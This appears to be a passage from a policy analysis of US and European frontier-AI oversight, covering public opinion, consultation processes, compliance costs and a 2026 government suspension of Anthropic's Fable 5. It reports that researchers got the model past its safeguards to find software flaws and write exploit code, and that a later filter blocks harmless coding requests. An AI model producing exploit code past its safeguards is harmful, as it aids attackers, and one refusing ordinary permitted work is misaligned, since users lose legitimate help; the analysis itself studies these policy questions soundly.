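Public opinion on the Accord's approach is clearer. A Quinnipiac University poll taken after the signing found that 86% of Americans would require AI companies to follow independent safety standards and that 74% had little or no trust in the companies' leaders, according to El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, an Egyptian news report. In an earlier Verasight poll, conducted in June, about rules the companies themselves had proposed, 43% thought the proposals mainly benefited the companies, 9% thought they mainly protected the public, and a third could not say.

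*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a spring 2025 survey of 2,000 American adults on whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" very capable AI systems, which is a different job from writing rules. The most common answer was "none of the above". Among those who did choose, more than half picked a partnership between countries or between government and business.

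Trust in government also depends on who is in office. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (February 2026) found that Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans about the government's ability to regulate AI. A standards process that relies on one administration's reputation could lose many of its supporters at the next election. Independent experts may keep public trust longer if the government does not choose them for their opinions.

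### Breadth, speed and technical depth

Wei and colleagues acknowledge that consulting more people can slow policy down, which is a serious drawback when models improve every month. The Accord took about a week and the European Code about ten months, but the Accord was less complete when it was signed. Its companies have until January 31, four months after the signing, to adopt minimum standards, which will be internal. It is therefore fairer to compare four months with ten.

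Public comment also explains only part of Europe's delay. The last round of written comments closed on March 30, 2025, and the Code came out more than three months later. Nemitz and Oueslati's complaint about special access for American companies dates from that period. A firm deadline for the last stage could have saved the Commission more time than skipping the third consultation.

Standards can be technically detailed without companies drafting them. Academics led the writing in both Europe and California, and they could ask developers for facts. But they needed the developers to answer. A convener with no legal power to demand answers has to offer companies something in return, and private meetings are the easiest thing to offer.

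Whether broader participation produced stronger standards is less clear. The European Code and SB 53 go further than the Accord, but both had legislative backing. NIST's consortium had more members than the California group but created no duties. Legal backing therefore seems to explain the strictness of a standard better than the number of participants does.

Participants seem to have had more effect on which subjects came up. Writers' organizations helped keep copyright on the agenda for the European Code, which has a chapter on it. California's academics recommended protection for whistleblowers. Neither subject appears in the Accord, and an executive at the September lunch would have had little reason to raise either.

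A narrow meeting is still the right choice in an emergency. If a model has found a way into hospital computers, officials need to meet with its developer and a few security experts the same day. They have time to gather comments on a lasting standard for audits or incident reports.

For standards of that kind, a convener could get most of the benefits of both approaches by using a small drafting group and publishing its work. Independent experts would write the text, meet developers on technical points and keep minutes of those meetings. Everyone else would have three weeks to comment, about as long as Europe allowed on its third draft. The drafters would then publish a list of the main changes, with who asked for each one and why the drafters accepted it. Nobody can settle the argument over Meta's influence because Europe's process lacked such a list. Brookings wants civil society to have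 seats in any international standards process, and the list would show whether its representatives had changed anything.

The Super Intelligence Force could try this with its own report, which is due around February 12, 2027. Publishing a draft in the first week of January would give the public three weeks to comment and the Force more than two weeks to revise.

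## Does oversight slow innovation?

Opponents of stronger oversight worry that rules will make companies slower to build and sell better AI. Three weeks of public comment would not do this, since it would delay the Force's report but not any model. How much a rule slows companies depends on which of four burdens it imposes.

Delay is the time a finished model spends waiting for permission or a test. Paperwork is the staff time that goes into reports, records and answers to officials. Uncertainty means not knowing what the government will allow, which makes it risky to invest in a model or build a product on one. A barrier to new firms is a cost that a large company can easily afford but a start-up cannot.

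| Kind of oversight | Delay | Paperwork | Uncertainty | Barrier to new firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing safety documents and reporting incidents | None | Some, less for companies that already publish | Low if the law defines its terms | Low if small firms are exempt |
| Outside audits | None, unless release has to wait for the audit | Heavy | Depends on whether auditors use the same criteria | High if small firms must pay for one |
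| Government test before release, with a deadline | Up to the deadline | Moderate | Low if the criteria are public | Moderate |
| Sudden order with no set procedure | Unknown in advance | Light at first | Very high | High for a firm with one product |

### What a 30-day review costs

How much a delay matters depends partly on how close the competition is. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed the best closed models on sale by about three months. If every closed model waited 30 days for a government review, the closed models' lead would shrink from about 90 days to 60.

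The real loss would often be smaller, because companies test their models before release anyway. Suppose a developer spends 20 days on its own final safety tests. If officials start their review at the same time, it adds only 10 days, or a ninth of the lead. If the company's tests take a month, the review adds nothing. But a company that keeps changing its model during those tests would have to give officials an early version, so they would learn less about the finished product.

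The delay also doesn't build up from one model to the next. A developer can train its next model while officials examine the current one, so a 60-day lead stays at 60 days. That would change if the rule also stopped the developer from using the new model internally, since developers increasingly use their latest models to help build the next ones.

A voluntary review puts the companies that take part at a disadvantage to rivals that don't. Participants that wait equally long keep their positions relative to one another, but the August framework exempts open-weight models, so the developers of those models would gain up to 30 days on every participant. A mandatory review would at least treat all companies selling in the United States alike.

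Raschka's figure comes from general benchmark scores. For hacking, the danger the review is meant to catch, UK AISI put the gap at four to seven months. A month is a seventh to a quarter of that.

### How Fable 5 disappeared and came back

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released the same underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with heavy safeguards. Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, a program for defending computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak.

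Researchers at Amazon then found a narrower way past the safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of their report, and at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department.

The letter barred all foreign nationals from using either model. In *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026), Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official who worked on AI and chips, called it an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that imposes an export restriction on one company. American export law can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export even if that person is in California. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, three days after Fable 5 went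 on sale.

National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. It adds that a company that had connected Fable 5 to its sales software, internal tools and the agents that maintained its code would have had to find each connection and switch it to another model, even if all its staff were American.

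Anthropic spent the next two weeks reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including an open-weight Chinese one, could find the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration. If that is right, removing Fable 5 denied attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, but it also reports that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

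The company also trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. Its lasting drawback is that it stops harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

On June 26 the government let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30 (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described the result as a fragile truce. According to *The Weekly Inference*, a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe, Anthropic agreed to search for its own security flaws, coordinate future launches with the government and report malicious use. It also promised officials computing power for their tests and earlier access to its most advanced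 models.

### Sudden orders compared with known procedures

The sudden order kept Fable 5 offline for about 18 days, while a review under the June order can take 30. The sudden order was therefore less disruptive if delay is the only measure.

The withdrawal was much more disruptive in other ways. A customer waiting for a model under review can keep using the old one, but a withdrawal breaks products people are already using. Nobody knew on June 12 whether the models would be back in a week or a year, so customers could not tell whether to wait or rebuild.

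The uncertainty also affected companies that had done nothing wrong. Four days after the letter, McGuire predicted that other developers would wonder whether they would get the same letter as soon as someone found a flaw in one of their powerful models. He warned that this could discourage investment at a time when the big technology companies were spending about $700 billion on equipment. Developers kept releasing frontier models through the autumn, so the feared halt did not happen, but some investors may have become more cautious in ways that are hard to see.

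A review before release might not have prevented any of this. Testers had already spent thousands of hours on Fable 5, and the Amazon technique still surfaced days later. The government had no rule for what to do when someone finds a weakness in a model already on sale.

Anthropic has begun drafting part of such a rule with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Their proposed scale would score a jailbreak on four questions:

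- How far does it take an attacker beyond tools that already exist?
- How many kinds of attack does it help with?
- How much skill and effort does it take to use?
- How easily could someone discover it?

If Anthropic's tests were sound, the Amazon technique would have scored very low on the first question. A published rule could give the developer, say, a week to repair a minor weakness and reserve immediate withdrawal for the worst ones. Companies should not set the final scores, because they would be judging how serious their own models' weaknesses are.

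A flaw that let any user attack a hospital would still justify an order within hours. An emergency power with written conditions, like the one in the FRONTIER Act, would be disruptive too, but developers could at least plan for it.

### Medical devices and clear guidance

The best evidence on whether clear rules save time comes from medicine. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve high-risk devices, such as artificial heart valves, before companies can sell them. In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, Ariel Stern (2017) compared how long the FDA took to approve the first device of a new kind and later ones.

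Pioneers waited 7.2 months (34%) longer than followers, which implies waits of about 28 and 21 months. Stern roughly calculates that such a delay costs more than 7% of the total expense of bringing a high-risk device to market. Small firms were also less likely to be pioneers, as one would expect if they find it harder to pay for the wait.

Stern found that approval times had little to do with how novel the technology was, but were meaningfully shorter once the FDA had published objective guidelines for that kind of device. Much of the extra wait therefore seems to come from applicants and officials having to work out what evidence is enough.

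This finding applies fairly well to AI, where developers also bring officials products with abilities that nobody has assessed before. It supports publishing the August framework and a description of the NSA's threshold. The size of the effect does not carry over, however. The FDA's reviews lasted around two years, which left plenty of time to save, while the AI review is limited to 30 days. Guidelines for testing AI agents may also need changing within months, whereas those for a heart valve can stay useful for many years. And because an agency tends to publish guidelines once it understands a product, some of the time saved may come from its experience rather than from the guidelines.

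### Phone apps and Europe's privacy law

The best-known warning about the harm broad rules can do comes from a study of phone apps. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. The European Union's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), took effect partway through that period, in May 2018.

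Janssen and colleagues estimate that the law caused about a third of the available apps to leave the store. The number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. In their economic model of the market, the law's long-run effect was to cut both app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third. A large part of the loss came from apps that never appeared. Developers cannot tell beforehand which app will succeed, so a rule that discourages thousands of doubtful projects will also stop a few that would have become popular.

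The study mainly compares the same store before and after the law, so other market changes around 2018 could explain some of the drop. It also doesn't put a value on the privacy people gained.

We can infer little about frontier AI laws from these numbers, because the GDPR applied to one-person developers as well as to Google, while the three state laws put their heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. A single training run large enough to count under California's law costs tens of millions of dollars, according to *SB 53 FAQs*, an explainer on an early version of the bill. Few start-ups could afford that, with or without a safety law. Frontier developers below the revenue line need only write a simpler report, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

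The study is a better guide to laws that cover everyone who uses AI. It also shows why exemptions matter. The cheapest audit in the plan by Brundage and colleagues would cost up to $600,000, which is about 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million but 12% for a start-up that takes in $5 million.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose writing this distinction into law by regulating large developers as companies, instead of regulating particular models or uses. This would protect new firms from compliance costs, but a small firm that found a cheap way to build a dangerous model would also escape oversight.

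### What compliance costs

Companies have published little about what frontier AI rules cost them, and most available estimates come from people who support or oppose the rules.

*How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) examines a reporting rule that the Commerce Department proposed under President Biden and never completed. The department estimated that compliance would take 5,000 hours a year for all companies together, which industry groups called far too low. Rinehart, who works at the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, asked three AI models to act as a compliance officer and estimate the hours. He repeated the exercise for New York's RAISE Act in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (Rinehart, 2025), using a stricter version of the bill than the one that became law.

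While the EU was still negotiating rules for general-purpose models, The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of complying with them. The Future Society wanted strict rules and used the estimate to argue for them. *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* cites a German government estimate of the cost for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job.

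| Rule | Who made the estimate | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed US reporting rule | Commerce Department | 333 hours a year for each company, if 15 were covered |
| Proposed US reporting rule | Three AI models | 280 to 1,140 hours for each company in the first year |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 version | Several AI models | 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year, then 280 to 1,600 a year |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | A think tank that favored strict rules | 0.07% to 1.34% of the total investment in a model |
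| EU rules for high-risk systems | German Federal Statistical Office | About $600,000 to start, then $100,000 a year |

*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites a much higher figure, a 2021 estimate that complying with the AI Act could make up as much as 17% of the cost of an AI system. That estimate predates the final law, and 17% is more plausible for a small high-risk product than for a frontier model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop.

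The California Legislature's fiscal analysis of SB 53 covers the state's own expenses, about $2 million a year and eight posts at the Department of Justice, but the legislature did not estimate what the law would cost developers. The added paperwork may be modest for the leading companies. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that a developer meets that part of the law if it already publishes the required details in the document accompanying each new model.

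The European Commission gave an indirect estimate of compliance costs in November 2025, when it proposed lighter AI Act duties for small and mid-sized companies. It expected the change to save these companies at least €225 million a year, Eunews (2025) reported. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU’s Digital and AI Omnibus* criticizes the savings estimates behind the wider package as simplistic and one-sided, because other effects could outweigh the savings.

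Even the highest estimate for New York, 2,810 hours, is small for the companies covered. At $400 an hour, a high rate for compliance work, that would cost about $1.1 million, or 0.2% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold. But a count of hours leaves out delay, uncertainty, and what Anthropic's customers lose whenever the new filter blocks a harmless request.

AI may soon do much of the paperwork that oversight requires. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) has published a proposal by two writers who usually disagree about regulation. They expect AI to make reports and routine safety tests much cheaper, but note that software cannot shorten a waiting period set by law. They suggest that some rules should take effect only when an AI tool can check compliance accurately at a set price, such as $10,000 per model, so that small firms never face a large bill. The writers concede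 that an administration hostile to regulation could delay such a rule for years by declining to certify any tool.

### Radical optionality

Some measures may improve safety while barely slowing innovation. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) of the Institute for Law & AI recommend that governments adopt all of these now and hold off on stricter rules until they know more. They assume that AI could change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, perhaps within ten years, and that nobody can predict how. If so, governments that wait until the danger is obvious will have no time to hire experts or learn how to handle secret information, and detailed rules written today will probably be wrong.

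Winter and Bullock would therefore have governments collect confidential reports from developers, require some public disclosure, protect employees who report dangers, pay for testing bodies and specialists, and set voluntary security standards. Regulators could update the definition of a frontier model without a new law. Taxpayers would bear most of the cost, and Winter and Bullock would let governments spend almost without limit, given what is at stake. They leave out wider emergency powers because a government could use these against a company it disliked.

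Winter and Bullock's claim that companies would hardly notice is a little too optimistic. They describe the proposed Commerce Department rule as requiring about five companies to each send one email every few months. But someone also has to do the work described in the email. The department's estimate of 5,000 hours would come to 1,000 hours for each of the five companies, which is only about half of one employee's working year. Winter and Bullock accept that audits are more of a burden than reports.

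Libertarian critics object more to what might follow the first duties than to the duties themselves. The R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI* describes the view of the institute's analyst Adam Thierer, who favors "permissionless innovation", meaning that experiments should go ahead unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat. He would use narrow laws to deal with particular abuses. On this view, an agency with staff and reporting powers will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock reply that Congress and the White House can supervise the agency.

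That reply, written in April, looks weaker after June, when people close to the president helped shape the action against Anthropic. But the Fable 5 episode is also a problem for the critics, because it shows that a government with little capacity to oversee AI can still intervene. The government had no AI law and only a small testing center, yet it used a law meant for exports to take the most advanced model off the market. Bullock (2026) argues that if the public suddenly demands action, companies may prefer a regulator that can act competently and precisely.

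The evidence on whether light duties become heavier is mixed. New York set a shorter deadline for reporting incidents than California had, and Illinois added a yearly audit. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* warned companies preparing for California's law that New York's requirements were stricter. Within six months of the June order, which created a voluntary review, a mandatory version was before Congress.

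However, individual bills have tended to become less demanding before passing into law. According to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), Governor Hochul and legislators agreed on lower penalties and the $500 million revenue test when the governor signed the act. SB 53 required less of developers than the vetoed SB 1047, and amendments then narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. None of the state laws has been in force for a full year, so it is too early to know whether legislators will add to them.

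Congress could limit the growth of a reporting duty by making it expire after three years unless legislators vote to renew it. The law could also require the agency to publish how long each review took and how many hours companies spent on compliance, so that legislators would have this data when they vote on renewal.
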